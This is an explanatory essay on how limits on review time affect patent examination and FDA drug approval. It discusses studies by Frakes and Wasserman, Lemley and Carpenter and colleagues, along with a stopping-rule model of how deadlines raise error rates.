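Frakes and Wasserman studied decisions by about 9,000 examiners on 1.4 million patent applications filed since March 2001 and closed by July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions at one grade with the same person's decisions at another, so differences between strict and lenient examiners couldn't produce the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners are unlikely to have received better inventions.

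| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | Up 10 to 19 points |
| Obviousness as a share of the grounds for rejection | 45% | Down 5 points |
| Share of a patent's prior-art citations that came from the examiner | 55% | Down 2 to 5 points |
| US patents that the European and Japanese offices also allowed | 44% | Down 7 points |

The lower figures in the ranges come from calculations that separate the effect of promotion from that of years of experience. The citations are a rough measure of how hard the examiner searched. The last row covers only inventions whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where the standards are similar and the offices spend more on each application.

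A seven-point fall is large for an average. Suppose that grants rose from 60 to 70 per hundred applications while the share of granted patents that also passed abroad fell from 48 to 41 per cent. About 29 patents would pass abroad in both cases, so the ten extra grants would not have increased that number. The real figures come from different groups of applications, so this example gives only a sense of scale.

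Promotion reduces an examiner's time, but it also raises their pay, and the last two promotions bring less supervision. However, grants also jumped at the earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same, and pay rises within a grade didn't increase grants. Examiners who stayed in one grade for long enough granted fewer patents. From their ninth year at GS-14, their grant rate was more than five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners get better at building a case for rejection until a promotion takes away some of the time they need for it. Informal changes in supervision seem unlikely to explain this pattern, because supervisors would have had to relax at the earlier promotions and then become stricter again as each examiner gained experience.

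The study is strong evidence that the time examiners have affects their decisions. The evidence that the extra patents are invalid is weaker, since it depends on treating the foreign offices as a guide to what American examiners would have decided with more time. The direction of the effect also depends on which decision is the default. If applicants had to prove that their inventions deserved patents, examiners who ran out of time would probably reject more good inventions, so the shortage of time would lead to false vetoes.

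Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling every examiner's hours per application would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 percentage points, or roughly 40,000 to 100,000 fewer patents a year. But on a fixed budget, the patent office would review only half as many applications. They cite an estimate that making applicants wait another year could cost the world economy close to $12 billion.

### Where an extra hour matters most

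*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later study of drug patents, separates primary patents from secondary ones. A primary patent covers a drug's active ingredient. A secondary patent covers something else about the drug, such as a slow-release version, and can keep cheaper generic copies off the market after the primary patent expires. Examiners have good tools for searching chemical structures and fairly clear rules for new molecules. Deciding whether a slow-release version was obvious takes a wider search and more judgement, so a shortage of time should harm the review of secondary patents more.

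The study compared patents from the year before an examiner's promotion with patents from the year after. Among secondary patents, the share that the European office also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points, against an average of 86 per cent. Among primary patents it fell by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The share for secondary patents was steady before the promotion, dropped right after it and rose gradually over the following year.

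Two further comparisons support the explanation that examiners were short of time. The drop was smaller when the European office had acted first, possibly because the American examiner may have been able to read its search report. In February 2010, the American office gave every examiner two more hours per application, a reform unrelated to promotion, pay or supervision, and the share of new secondary patents that also passed in Europe rose.

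These results fit the model in which the discriminating power of review, D, varies with the proposal. An extra hour or two makes little difference if an examiner can settle a question quickly, but a considerable difference if she would otherwise leave it half answered. An agency with spare hours should therefore give them to the applications whose reviews are ending too early, which aren't always the most valuable applications.

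### The case for staying ignorant

Even if examiners let bad patents through, preventing this may cost more than it saves. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that the office is right not to find out whether most patents are valid, because most never matter. At most about 2 per cent ever lead to a lawsuit, and fewer than 0.2 per cent reach trial. Lemley estimated that about 5 per cent either lead to a lawsuit or earn royalties without one. Owners abandon nearly two thirds of patents early by not paying the renewal fees.

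Lemley worked out what would happen if the office doubled examination from 18 hours to 36:

| | 18 hours | 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 275,000 | 247,500 |
| Cost of an original application | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of a continuing application | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| Total cost of applications | $4.33 billion | $5.85 billion |
| Cost of litigation and licensing | $2.62 billion | $2.36 billion |

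The costs in the table include what applicants pay their lawyers as well as the patent office's fees. Lemley assumed that longer examination would stop a tenth of the patents and therefore save a tenth of the later legal costs. On that assumption, society would spend an extra $1.52 billion to save $262 million.

The conclusion holds even if the assumptions change substantially. Courts find 46 per cent of patents invalid when they reach a final judgment on validity. If longer examinations could stop that share of all litigated and licensed patents, they would save $1.21 billion, which is still less than the cost. Lemley calculated that longer examinations would save more than they cost only if the office made perfect decisions in 36 hours and the courts stopped hearing challenges to validity.

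Lemley would rather spend the money on the few patents that end up in dispute, where lawyers and experts already spend hundreds or thousands of hours on whether the patent is valid. This amounts to accepting and keeping watch. The patent office can't tell which applications will matter, but later disputes reveal this without the office having to investigate. For most patents, the expected loss from a wrong decision is too small to justify even a short investigation.

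The argument assumes that an invalid patent does little harm until its owner asserts it. *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017), a policy proposal, describes harms that may never reach a court because the patent deters the people who would have challenged it. Competitors may avoid a line of research because someone holds a patent on it. If a dominant rival owns a patent in a new company's field, the company may fail to raise money, and its customers may stay away for fear of being sued.

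### Doing the sum again

Lemley had to assume how many patents a longer examination would stop. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, used estimates from real decisions and concluded the opposite, that savings on litigation and applications would exceed the cost of the extra hours. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million.

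The two sides disagree about how many patents the extra time would stop, but they disagree more about the cost. Lemley assumed that doubling the hours would cut grants by 10 per cent, while the 2017 study implied a cut of 13 to 34 per cent. With Lemley's other figures, the larger cut would save between $340 million and $890 million, still well short of $1.52 billion. Lemley also expected applicants to pay their lawyers more as examiners raised more objections, while Frakes and Wasserman count lower application costs among the benefits.

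More examination time could reduce application costs by deterring weak applications. In the study of drug patents, Frakes and Wasserman suggest that giving examiners 50% more time for secondary patents might deter up to 937 applications a year and save $25.5 million. This assumes that companies would cut their applications in proportion to the fall in their chance of success, but nobody has measured whether they would.

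The office's own costs are easier to estimate. Frakes and Wasserman multiply examiners' salaries by 2.04 to cover benefits, office space, managers and the replacement of staff who leave. Their *Online Appendix to Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) also uses multipliers of 1.5 and 2.5. With those, the $660 million would become about $485 million and $810 million, both below the estimated savings.

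The drug-patent study includes a separate calculation for a smaller reform, which would give examiners 50 per cent more time for secondary drug patents. The extra hours would cost about $20 million a year. Fewer lawsuits would save $32.2 million, with a 95 per cent range of $4.3 million to $46.5 million. On legal costs alone, the reform would probably pay for itself.

Cheaper drugs would matter far more. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the last patent on an average drug would expire 162 days earlier. Courts would have removed about two thirds of those days anyway, which leaves 52. Across the 119 or so drugs the FDA approves each year, generic competition would arrive a combined 16.9 years sooner. Consumers would gain about $3.9 billion in today's money. Most of this would come out of manufacturers' revenue, and the gain from more people using the drugs would be only about $90 million.

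Lower revenue could also discourage companies from developing drugs. Because estimates of how strongly companies respond to market size vary widely, Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the reform could lead to anywhere from 0.15 to 1.1 fewer new drugs a year. At the high end, the loss would cancel out consumers' $3.9 billion gain if each missing drug was worth $3.5 billion after research costs, compared with $26 billion at the low end. The best review budget here depends more on how much patents encourage research than on how well examiners work.

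### Objections to both calculations

Both sides of the dispute over doubling hours count mainly legal and administrative costs, because those are the easiest to measure. Written Description (2014), a patent-law blog, points out that a full comparison would also include prices for consumers, uncertainty for innovators, whether society benefits from correctly granted patents, and whether clearer rules could replace some of the standards that take so long to apply. A clearer rule would raise D, so the office could make better decisions without more hours.

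Some critics reject the aim of stopping more patents. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) called the recommendation on examiners' time "seemingly innocuous" but argued that the focus on bad patents had badly harmed the American patent system. The promotion studies show that examiners with more time reject more applications and grant patents that fare better abroad. The studies can't settle the critics' complaint, though, because they don't show how many good inventions would be among the extra rejections.

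The legal scholar Duffy (2019) contrasts rational ignorance with an older aspiration in administrative law that agencies should give reasons for their decisions. Duffy also traces a long trend towards a more knowledgeable Patent Office. From 1793 to 1836, the United States registered patents without examining them.

Giving examiners more time would also leave other pressures to grant patents in place. In 2016 an examination cost the office about $4,200, but a large company paid only $1,600 for it. The office recovered much of the difference from fees it collects only on granted patents, and Frakes and Wasserman found in earlier work that it granted more patents when it was short of money. Granting a patent is also the surest way to close a file, because applicants can start again after a rejection. Such repeat applications made up more than 40 per cent of the backlog. Frakes and Wasserman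 propose raising the examination fee to cover the cost of examination, limiting repeat applications and giving more time to senior examiners in particular.

### How a deadline changes a stopping rule

Patent examiners have a limited number of hours, while drug reviewers are supposed to decide by a set date. Such a deadline affects some reviews much more than others. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, compare it to a dean's rule that professors may spend no more than 30 minutes on a term paper. The rule doesn't affect a professor who spends 15 minutes, but it greatly affects one who usually spends an hour.

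In the earlier example of a stopping rule, a bad proposal lost nine times as much as a good one gained. The overseer's best plan was to accept at eight net passes and veto at four net failures, however long that took. Suppose instead that she can run at most 20 checks. If she has reached neither threshold by then, she should accept a proposal with at least four net passes, since the risk that it is bad is below 10 per cent, and veto it otherwise.

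| | No deadline | Deadline at 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals accepted | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Good proposals vetoed | 6% | 20% |

The deadline makes the regulator accept more bad proposals and veto more good ones. Most of the bad proposals she accepts get through because time has run out. Acceptances at the deadline make up more than a third of the total, and 3.7 per cent of them are bad, compared with 0.4 per cent of the proposals she accepts at eight net passes.

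She would also make some decisions shortly before the deadline. With two checks left and six net passes, she cannot fall below four, so she may as well accept at once. Approvals should therefore cluster just before a deadline, and their average quality should be lower.

An overseer can sometimes miss a deadline and accept a penalty. At four net passes, accepting the proposal is worth 0.41 to her, while continuing without a time limit is worth 0.78 after a deduction for the checks. She should therefore accept rather than continue if the penalty is more than about 0.37. Carpenter and colleagues argue that an agency feels such a penalty more sharply than the damage from a poor decision. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and it may quickly lead to a budget cut, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear.

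### Drugs approved just before the deadline

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. The agency now has six months to review a "priority" drug, one that meets an important medical need. For most other drugs, it has had ten months since 1997. Carpenter and colleagues combined the FDA's approval dates with records of what happened to each drug on the market.

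They found the bunching that the model predicts, and also that drugs approved just before a deadline had higher rates of later safety problems, including market withdrawals, severe new warnings and safety alerts. One possible reason, suggested by data from the FDA's advisory committees, is that a deadline cuts short the last stage of a review, when the agency settles a drug's label and its plans for managing risks. Doctors given a poor label may prescribe a useful drug to the wrong patients, so some of the harm could come from how the agency approved a drug, even if approving it was right.

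It is harder to say how much of the difference the deadline caused. In the numerical example, the proposals still undecided after 20 checks have mixed evidence, and they would be riskier than the early acceptances even if the overseer took a little longer. Real drugs that reach the deadline may also be difficult to judge. Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs with similar characteristics to reduce this problem, but matching can't remove differences that aren't in the records. Drugs approved soon after a deadline are a useful comparison because their reviews were also long.

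An earlier article on the same question by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) had provoked a debate with FDA officials, including Clark Nardinelli. The later study covers a longer period and links the safety problems it recorded to tens of thousands of additional hospital stays, adverse reactions and deaths. This was not its main subject, however, and the total doesn't measure how much of this harm patients would have avoided if the FDA had taken a few more weeks.

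The deadlines may do more good than harm even if safety problems rise, because patients get effective drugs sooner. Lists of withdrawals and warnings don't include that benefit. In the example, the overseer is also right to accept a proposal at four net passes once time is up, because its risk of 5.9 per cent is below her threshold of 10 per cent. To judge the deadlines, a legislature would have to compare the extra errors with everything patients gain from earlier decisions.

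### From ten months to two

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would let selected companies get a decision within one or two months of their final application, instead of ten to twelve. The patent studies and the deadline studies provide little evidence about a change that large. Frakes and Wasserman measured what happens when an examiner loses a tenth of her hours per application, and even promotion all the way from GS-7 to GS-14 only halves those hours. Carpenter and colleagues compared approvals near the end of reviews that had already lasted months.

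The FDA can shorten a review without cutting the hours of work that go into it. It could assign more people to an application or start reading parts of it before the rest arrives. Those changes would address a shortage of working hours, like the one that keeps patent examiners from finishing a search. But extra staff can't replace evidence that appears only with time, such as the letter about nerve damage that Frances Kelsey came across in a medical journal several months after she received the thalidomide application.
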